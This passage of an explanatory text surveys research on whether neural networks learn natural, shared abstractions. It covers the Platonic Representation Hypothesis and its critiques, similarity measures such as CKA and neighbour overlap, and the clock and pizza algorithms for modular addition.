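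The effect of extra tasks gives more support to the view that abstractions are natural, because it comes from what the network has to do rather than from a researcher's preferences. A language model performs many tasks with shared parts, which might eliminate most rival explanations. But it is also far larger than the XOR networks, and size had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues varied size and tasks separately, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger in a language model.

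Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may run many algorithms in a minimal sense, but deny that every one of them explains the network's behavior. They imagine a circuit that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. One part works out whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses the result, and another part computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Under a complicated enough translation, this circuit counts as running an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. They grant this, but wouldn't want to explain the circuit's success that way.

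They think a good explanation also predicts what a system will do in new situations. A child who succeeds with shapes and faces by really comparing two relations should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, which found that locating variables with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

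This reply keeps much of the claim that abstractions are natural, because people choose which behaviour to predict but not whether an algorithm predicts it. The requirement also excludes the flexible maps that failed on new names, but it doesn't exclude every parasite. The added neuron would record gender in new sentences as reliably as in old ones, and the maps that Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained on real models worked on examples they hadn't seen. To catch a parasite, researchers also have to remove the supposed variable and check whether the model can still do the task.

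## Do different models come to represent the world alike?

Tests on a single network are weak evidence about whether its concepts are natural to the world, so researchers also compare different networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the best-known claim about how alike networks become in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, even if their designs and training goals differ, and even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption would be two shadows of the same event.

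Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different models might come to represent the world alike. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Likewise, the small networks that computed several logic gates had fewer valid explanations than those that computed one. Second, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size.

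Only some of this supports the idea that the shared concepts are natural to the world. A representation that works for many tasks probably reflects something those tasks have in common. But if all networks share a bias towards certain solutions, that bias could make them converge whatever the world is like.

### Comparing two arrangements

To compare two networks, researchers show both the same items and score how alike the networks' arrangements of those items are. This score is called representational similarity. Researchers can't compare the networks neuron by neuron, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons and the neurons have no common order.

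Huh and colleagues mainly used neighbour overlap. For each item $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items that network $A$ places closest to it, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for network $B$. With $n$ items, the score is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose an image model and a text model each place five animals along a line, and we look at each animal's two nearest neighbours.

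| Animal | Image model: position and neighbours | Text model: position and neighbours | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0: sparrow, penguin | 0: sparrow, penguin | 2 |
| Sparrow | 1: robin, penguin | 1: robin, penguin | 2 |
| Penguin | 5: trout, salmon | 3: sparrow, robin | 0 |
| Trout | 7: salmon, penguin | 9: salmon, penguin | 2 |
| Salmon | 8: trout, penguin | 10: trout, penguin | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8. The image model puts the penguin with the fish, and the text model puts it with the birds. If the two arrangements were unrelated, the expected overlap would be $k/(n-1) = 2/4 = 0.5$, so 0.8 is only 0.3 above chance.

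Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how far apart the items are. Let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of network $A$'s activations for items $i$ and $j$, which is large when the activations are long and point the same way, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for network $B$. After shifting each network's activations so that their average is zero, we write these tables as $\bar K$ and $\bar L$, and

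$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from rotation, reflection and overall size. For items on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions. In the animal example it is 0.90, and unrelated arrangements would score 0.25 on average.

### The original evidence

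Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by looking at each image's nearest neighbours, the other images that a model represents most similarly. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more of these neighbours in common than models that did badly. The researchers then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more a caption's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its image in the vision models.

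The highest overlap between an image model and a text model was 0.16, about 16 times what chance would produce but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They also proved that convergence occurs in an idealised world. Suppose every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. Any two events then occur together equally often as images and as descriptions. Some training methods lead a network to place items so that their inner product is, up to a constant,

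$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together in time. The formula compares that with how often they would do so by chance. An image network and a text network would both learn these values and would therefore arrange events identically.

Real images and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words may not fully convey, and a belief in freedom of speech, which is hard to show in an image. They expect two networks to converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

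### How much agreement is due to chance?

Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend when they used CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that even that kind of trend could come from the sizes of the models.

Width, the number of values in an activation, can inflate CKA. With limited data, two unrelated sets of activations have a positive CKA, and the score rises with width. For 1,024 items and purely random activations, CKA is about 0.2 with 256 values per activation and about 0.8 with 4,096. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary in fewer independent ways, but it still favours wider models. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on $k$ and the number of items.

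Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the highest similarity score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 scores, and the highest will look good even if the models are unrelated.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the highest score. They did this many times to find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

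$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

For example, a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They also found that the distances between neighbours differed between models. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on an overall geometry. The name refers to Aristotle's discussion of relations.

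This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, but it keeps much of what matters for shared concepts. If Rosch was right that categories follow clusters of correlated attributes, two learners can have the same categories as long as they group the same things together, even if they disagree on how much further a robin is from a trout than from a penguin. Distances matter more in Gärdenfors's account, because they determine which prototype an item is closest to.

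### Larger sets and finer distinctions

Agreement about neighbours also depends on the size of the set. In a small set, two models may pick the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because the set contains only one other car. In a set of a million items, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same model of car. The two models then disagree, even though both choices are sensible.

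Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured how the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's changes as the set of items grows. With ten neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. With only the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, which also falls as the set grows, but two models with the same representation would agree however many items there were.

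The overlap held steady when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the set. Ten items are about 1 per cent of 1,024, and the same share of the largest set is 150,000 items. So image and text models agree about which items are broadly similar but mostly disagree about which are most similar. Koepke and colleagues add that the neighbour overlap that remained after Gröger's calibration also reflected broad similarity, since ten neighbours among 1,024 items is a coarse comparison.

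When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set in the same way for pairs of language models and pairs of vision models, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the drop isn't an inevitable result of using more items.

Captions might leave out details that would allow finer agreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a model write captions of up to 500 words for a large set of labelled photographs. Longer captions increased the similarity, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They also correlated the two models' complete lists of pairwise distances. On this measure, a vision model and a text model reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the similarity between two vision models, compared with 83 to 92 per cent on CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad directions.

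The remaining differences between language and vision models are systematic. Different language models arranged photographs within a single class in very similar ways, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Vision models also had consistent fine arrangements, but these differed from those of the language models. Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to animals with overlapping Umwelten, Uexküll's term for the world as each animal perceives it.

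They also found that similarity to a vision model has levelled off for recent language models that score well on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The original trend partly continues on the tests Huh and colleagues used for common sense and predicting text. The comparison used a fixed family of vision models, so those models may be limiting the similarity.

The agreement on broad categories favours Wentworth's view that learners converge on information that many parts of the world share. For example, a photograph of a dog and a caption describing it both show that the animal is a dog. The disagreement about details favours Harwood's argument that learners need similar senses to form similar abstractions. This disagreement remained even when the captions were long and detailed, which is also a problem for the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis.

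### Which items are close, and how close?

Gröger and colleagues compared local with global agreement. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that this comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They therefore looked for a global measure that ignores distances.

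They chose the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. For animals on a line, it links each animal to the next. Both models in the example put the animals in the same order, so their trees are identical, although the models disagree about which animals are closest to the penguin.

You et al. measured the share of links that two models' trees have in common, using the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration. This score rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures were almost perfectly correlated across pairs (0.968). The researchers concluded that models also converge on global structure, as long as the measure ignores distances.

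Then they gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the models. With a strict version of this rule, under 6 per cent of the original agreement remained, both locally and globally. The strictness explains much of that fall, because a link whose relative length differed by 10 per cent counted for almost nothing. Larger models also no longer agreed much more than smaller ones, which is more informative because agreement should increase with size if the models' distances are converging.

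### Different tests, different answers

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies reached different conclusions partly because they tested claims of different strength. They arrange the tests by strength in a lattice, where one test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Some tests can't be ranked against each other. In this table, which simplifies the lattice, exact agreement at one level implies agreement at every level below it.

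| What the two models must share | Where it appears in the dispute |
|---|---|
| All distances | The convergence that Huh and colleagues predict |
| All distances, apart from overall scale | The requirement for a perfect CKA, which Gröger and colleagues calibrated |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | None of the main measures |
| The same nearest neighbours, or the same spanning tree | The evidence of Huh, Koepke and You and their colleagues |

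Neither test in the bottom row can be ranked above the other, because models can have the same tree but different neighbours, as in the animal example, or the same neighbours but different trees. Huh and colleagues supported a claim in the table's top row with evidence from the bottom row.

Shi and colleagues found that comparing spanning trees adds less than it seems to, because the overlap between trees mostly repeats the local result. A tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those that image and text models shared. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that they increased with model size.

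They also questioned the calibration. CKA's chance level is higher for layers whose activations vary in more independent ways. When researchers take the highest score across layers, the layer with the highest chance level largely sets the threshold, even if a different layer produced the score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.18, so the larger model looks less similar after calibration.

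Something like this happened in real models. In Meta's first LLaMA family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In two other families it removed most of the trend, and in a fourth the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers (the middle ones, or the last ones) instead of searching for the best pair, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

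That seems right, because the trends also depend on other choices. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of one family, the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap reversed. Two of the four families had only three sizes each, too few to establish any trend statistically. So the growth of neighbour overlap with ability, which survived Gröger's calibration, may also be less secure.

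Shi and colleagues interpret the effect of larger sets much as Koepke and colleagues do, but with a different emphasis. They attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison. As they enlarged the set from 256 to 16,384 images, each doubling reduced overlap by about a third for image–text pairs, about 14 per cent for pairs of vision models, and under 1 per cent for language models that differed only in their seeds. The finer scale explains why overlap can fall, but the pairs whose overlap falls much faster must also differ more in their details.

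Pretrained image and text models also differ in which pairs of items they represent as further apart. If they differed only by a consistent distortion, a single smooth rule could convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues found that a curved rule explained almost no more than a straight-line rule did.

The distances between representations can differ even when two networks learn the same thing. Shi and colleagues trained a simple linear network to compress and reconstruct its input, and compared runs with different initial weights and training samples. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs passed their tests for matching neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they used. With a penalty and enough data, the runs agreed reliably. The runs used much the same subspace with or without the penalty. In this network, the data determined the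 subspace, but without the penalty the distances within it depended on how training began. Those distances are a convention in the same sense as the individual directions SAEs find within a subspace, which change with every seed.

### A possible explanation in terms of features

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why models might share neighbours without sharing distances. They combine the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each object has a short list of attributes that is the same for every network. The direction that represents each attribute, and the weight the attribute gets, depend on the network's design and training.

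A penguin is a bird that swims. A network that weights swimming heavily will place it near the trout, and one that weights being a bird heavily will place it near the sparrow. A robin and a sparrow share so many attributes that almost any weights put them close together. Distances between objects can vary from network to network, but Bangachev and colleagues prove that two objects that share enough attributes must be close in every network if errors are small and the attribute directions overlap little.

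Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of many models. Image and text models were often more alike when described by their SAE features than by their original activations, as the theory predicts. Different models also arranged common English words more consistently than rare ones, which the researchers attribute to noise, because models see fewer examples of rare words.

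Of the results on images and text, this one is most closely connected to the features that interpretability researchers report. It favours the view that some attributes are natural to the world but their relative importance is not. However, SAEs tend to produce short lists of active features whatever they are trained on. Similar neighbours in two lists also don't show that any single feature in one model corresponds to one in the other.

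### Translation without a dictionary

Models that process the same kind of input can agree in much finer detail. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied text embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models produce to summarise a passage. Two models give seemingly unrelated lists for the same passage. Learning to translate between them normally requires many passages embedded by both models, but Jha and colleagues did it without any.

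Researchers trained a translator on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another. The translator's output had to be indistinguishable from the second model's real embeddings, translating there and back had to return the original, and passages had to stay about as similar to one another as before. This method can find the correct translation only if both models arrange meanings in much the same way, and if that arrangement is irregular enough that one translation fits better than any other.

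In the test, the researchers translated an embedding and looked for the closest match among 8,192 real ones. The closest match was the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs were easy because both models were built from the same earlier model, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. But the method also worked between models built from different ones, where methods that were given all the candidates in advance got almost none right.

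The translator did much worse on medical records, which were unlike its training text. It found the right record only 1 per cent of the time between one pair of models, but every time between another pair built on the same foundation. Jha and colleagues limit their version of the hypothesis to networks with the same training objective and kind of input.

This is strong evidence that text models share much of their fine structure, and it counts against the view that each network's arrangement is just one of many that would work equally well. But the shared structure, like language models' categories, could come from the human writing that all the models learned from.

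### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models are a useful comparison because many of them learn from physical data rather than human writing. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters and symbols, and others took the 3D positions of its atoms.

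Models that read small molecules as strings and models that read their shapes had more similar representations than any pair of image and text models in the study by Huh and colleagues. This is likely because the two inputs contain nearly the same information. The string specifies which atoms are joined, which largely determines the shape for these molecules. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures agreed almost twice as well as the best string and shape pairs for small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the best model.

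These results come closer than the image–text experiments to the idealised world in which Huh and colleagues proved convergence. They fit the view that learners converge when they have access to the same structure, even in different formats. Training data still had more influence than design. Two models with nearly the same design, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials, had very different representations.

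High similarity between models' representations can be a sign that the models are missing the same distinctions, not that they have learned something true. Edamadaka and colleagues tested models trained mostly on materials on a set of molecules unlike anything in that training. Nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information, and their energy predictions got worse. By global measures, their representations were more alike for these unfamiliar molecules than for familiar materials.

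Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether predicting the same environment makes networks more alike. They trained networks to predict what would happen in simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block or moving a rope. The networks had the same design but received their visual input from different pretrained vision models. At the start of training, their internal states were usually less alike than the visual inputs were. Further training generally made the networks that used transformer vision models more alike.

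The network with an older, convolutional vision model didn't converge with the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the design of the vision model, but that network was also the worst at planning. It succeeded in 26 per cent of block-pushing trials, while the others succeeded in at least 68 per cent. Huh and colleagues expect weak models to differ, so the result doesn't separate the effect of design from the effect of ability.

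### Does agreement show that models track one reality?

Philosophers have objected that no amount of similarity could establish the Platonic conclusion. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) bases its argument on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse caused a mistake. But the state is correlated just as reliably with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", so we can't tell from correlation alone which of these it represents.

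Measures of representational similarity use only how a network's activations vary from one item to another, so they cannot show whether the network has learned the right concept. If two image networks both learned to recognise fish by the fingers holding them, a photograph of a fish would have very similar neighbours in both networks, even though neither had learned what a fish is.

Landau and Keren's remedy is close to Yetman's conditions for representation. What a state represents depends on how the system uses it, and a state can acquire such a use through learning, as the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues. Landau and Keren say that until someone finds out how a network uses its states, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

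The objection is stronger against the conclusion that networks are recovering a single underlying reality than against the claim that some concepts are natural to the world. Natural concepts could explain why models develop similar useful structures, but so could shared habits of photography or writing. Similarity alone therefore doesn't establish either claim.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings have a common structure but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, and the paper argues that representations can't converge to a distribution because a distribution isn't a representation. Huh and colleagues' idealised proof partly answers this objection, because it specifies an arrangement of events, based on how often they occur together, that networks would converge to. Nobody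 has shown that real networks approach that arrangement.

Similarity is also limited as evidence about the inside of a network. It would distinguish a network with separate directions for colour and shape from the template matcher, because only the first places a blue triangle closer to a blue circle than to a red circle. But it can't decide between the dictionaries of six and nine directions, because both describe the same arrangement. Rotating all of a network's activations also changes what each neuron responds to while leaving every distance the same. So even if two models agreed on every distance, that wouldn't show which features or circuits are natural to either.

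## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

To find out whether two networks compute their answers in the same way, researchers have to examine the internal workings of both. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. On a clock, for example, three hours after ten is one, because the count starts again after twelve. Researchers can check a network on every possible sum, and they know several methods that would give the right answers.

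### Adding by turning a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorised these sums, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get the others right.

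The trained network places numbers around a circle and adds them by turning. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which is one full turn and 30 degrees more, the position of 1. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The right answer, 1, scores 1. But 2 and 12 score 0.87, so a little noise could produce a mistake.

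Adding a second circle makes the answer clearer. Suppose each number on it is 150 degrees further round than the last, so counting to twelve takes five full turns. On this circle, 2 and 12 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2 and the next-highest score is 1. The number of full turns is the circle's frequency, here 1 and 5. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It did no better than chance when they removed these five, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

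### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock algorithm and described a second one. They used a modulus of 59 and two designs of transformer. The designs differed in attention, the component that controls how much information moves from each position in the input. One had normal attention. The other gave every position equal weight, so it could average the two numbers' positions on the circle but not multiply them. The clock needs multiplication, because

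$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The pizza algorithm starts from the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is on a line through the centre at 15 degrees. So are the midpoints of 12 and 1, and of 11 and 2, which also add up to 1. Each line corresponds to one sum, and the network has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, like finding the slice of pizza that a piece of pepperoni is on. The midpoint of 4 and 9 is on the same line but on the other side of the centre, so the two sides have to count as the same. For this the network needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The resulting score is

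$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 12 and 1, but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the network can't distinguish the two pairs with a single pizza, even though their sums are different. It needs other circles, on which those numbers aren't opposite.

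The score of the right answer should therefore depend on the difference between the inputs in a pizza network, but not in a clock network. For the network with equal attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. When Zhong and colleagues left this network only one circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right and failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts.

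They also measured how similarly small changes to each of the two inputs' positions affect the output. The effects should be the same in a pizza network, because it only averages the positions, but generally not in a clock network. The similarity was 99 per cent for the network with equal attention and 33 per cent for the one with normal attention.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with designs between these two. As they increased the share of normal attention, the learned algorithm switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock. But only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among deeper networks the figure was 12 per cent or less. The rest used arrangements such as lines and more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained.

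### The same method with different parts

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested universality on a wider family of tasks, each based on a mathematical group. A group is a set of actions that combine to give other actions in the set. For example, there are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another always has the same effect as a third. The network takes the first two as input and has to output the third.

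Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks turn each action into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiply the two matrices, and find the action whose matrix fits the result. Turning a circle is a special case, since a matrix can describe a rotation. Most groups can be written as matrices in several basic ways, and in modular addition each frequency gives one of them.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on seven groups, using two network designs and four random seeds for each, and trained another 50 networks on the group of reorderings of five objects. They concluded that every network used the matrix method, but that the number and choice of matrix sets varied with the seed. They called this evidence for weak universality, meaning networks share general principles, and against strong universality, meaning they share particular features and circuits. They still hoped for something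 like a periodic table of possible features, with each network using a selection.

The frequencies a network uses can be arbitrary. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces them to the network's random starting point. When the modulus is prime, nothing in the task favours one frequency over another. If we double every number in a table of sums modulo 59, the sums are still correct, but a circle that had frequency 6 now has frequency 3. So a frequency can be natural to one network, because removing it ruins that network's answers, without being natural to arithmetic.

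The matrix method itself is also in dispute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studied networks trained on reorderings and attributed their success to cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that move the first object to third place. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) looked for an explanation that would cover both results. This seems to be the familiar problem of having several explanations for a single network, though the competing explanations may be partial descriptions of the same thing.

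### Are clocks and pizzas one algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They compare them to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order but store the list of places to visit differently. The machine code differs, but a programmer would say both programs run the same algorithm.

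Their shared algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large modular sum into smaller ones. To add 10 and 3 on a twelve-hour clock, we can use the remainders after dividing each number by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 after removing a 4, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9. The answer must be 1, the only number on both lists.

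This doesn't work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate lists. A neuron whose activity rises and falls with frequency $f$ is active for a set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different set, and the right answer is in all of these sets.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. By McCracken and colleagues' formula, with a modulus of 59, five random frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score. With a modulus of 5,900, nine are enough. In clock, pizza and plain networks without attention, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The exception, which they can't explain, is a network with a single hidden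 layer and no learned positions for the numbers. It uses every available frequency, which would be 29 for a modulus of 59.

They also replaced the neurons in trained networks with simple waves fitted to the neurons' behaviour, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent across a wide range of training settings. The later layers of deeper transformers needed an extra kind of wave. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn the frequencies for which the lists are exact. This is good evidence that the account describes something about the networks, because a method based on remainders would benefit from exact lists.

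In a second study, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared clocks and pizzas directly. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and looked at the inputs each group receives. If each neuron in a group responds to both numbers with waves that peak at the same place, the group depends on only two quantities, which give the midpoint used by the pizza. The possible midpoints fill a disc. If the peaks are unrelated, the group depends on four quantities, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

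Networks with normal attention had the same disc as the pizza networks, although they had been thought to be clocks. Two quantities explained over 99 per cent of the variation, even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. A plain network that adds the two inputs together also formed a disc, while one that receives them side by side formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that a pure clock could exist but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

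Their own appendix gives some reason for doubt. They repeated both of Zhong's measurements and calculated how far apart the results were for different designs. On the measure based on small changes to the inputs, the distance between the supposed clocks and pizzas was 0.78, compared with 1.35 between the two plain designs. On the measure based on the difference between the inputs, the distances were 0.21 and 1.25. Both gaps were statistically significant, although the results overlapped too much to classify every network. They also found some first-layer neurons in the supposed clocks that respond partly to the sum $a+b$, as a clock would require. So the clocks appear to be mostly pizzas with a little multiplication added, which is a smaller difference than Zhong and colleagues described.

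### How coarse can a description be?

Whether these networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes.

| Description | Which networks it fits |
|---|---|
| Gives the right remainder for every sum | Every successful network, including one that memorised all the answers |
| Uses several frequencies, each of which narrows down the answer | All the designs that McCracken and colleagues tested |
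| Combines the inputs into a disc in the first layer | Mostly pizzas, supposed clocks and plain networks that add their inputs |
| Uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, and any other only by chance |

We can always find agreement between networks that succeed at the same task by describing them more abstractly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes this point formally. The one-step description "compute the answer" fits every network that succeeds. Adding detail reduces the number of networks a description fits, until a complete description fits only one. So the more a description leaves out, the less we learn about a network by finding that it fits.

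One safeguard is to require a description to rule out some networks that give the right answers. The description in the second row of the table does this by excluding a network that memorised every sum. Its prediction about the number of frequencies could also have been wrong.

We can also check whether the details it leaves out affect the predictions we care about. In a network with a disc, for example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) on the twelve-hour clock are both at the centre of the circle with frequency 1. If we copied that circle's part of the activation from one pair to the other, nothing would change. In a network with a torus, the two pairs are at different points, so the same intervention would change the scores. The third row can predict this difference, but the second can't. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either the torus or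 a flattened version of it, but flattening discards the information that distinguishes these two pairs.

So someone asking why networks generalise to new sums may need only the second row, while someone editing a network's activations needs the third and fourth. Whether two networks match at the chosen level is a fact about the networks.

Researchers can also find agreement between networks without leaving out detail. Networks trained to multiply with a modulus seemed to need almost every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had been arranging the numbers in the wrong order. With a modulus of 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, we can add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This turns multiplication into addition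 on a six-hour clock. With the numbers in this order, the networks use only a few frequencies. This is stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than a coarser description would be, because the new description is simpler and still accounts for the individual neurons.

The same algorithm also appears in less similar networks. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures combines waves in the same way. In a network trained on a more complicated arithmetic task, *Assign and Add* (2026) found a neuron that almost perfectly matched the wave predicted for modular addition. But all these tasks contain modular addition, whose mathematics is unusually tidy. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks such as writing an essay, for which nobody can list the possible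 algorithms.

### One picture from two very different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's output can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

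The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variants. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout but random starting weights, and trained it in the usual way to copy the first one's output. The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their neurons differ. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular, patchy patterns, and symmetry appears only in the final picture.

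Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network draw the two sides of the skull, though one part could have drawn both. It is entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. They showed this by changing one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some of the weights opened the mouth or closed one eye. In the trained network, changing single weights distorted the skull and usually broke its symmetry.

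The trained network might contain the same features in directions that don't line up with its neurons, as with the colour variable in the two-neuron example. Kumar and colleagues tested this by looking at the main directions of variation and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the networks still differed. This makes a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't exclude a more complicated mapping between the networks' features.

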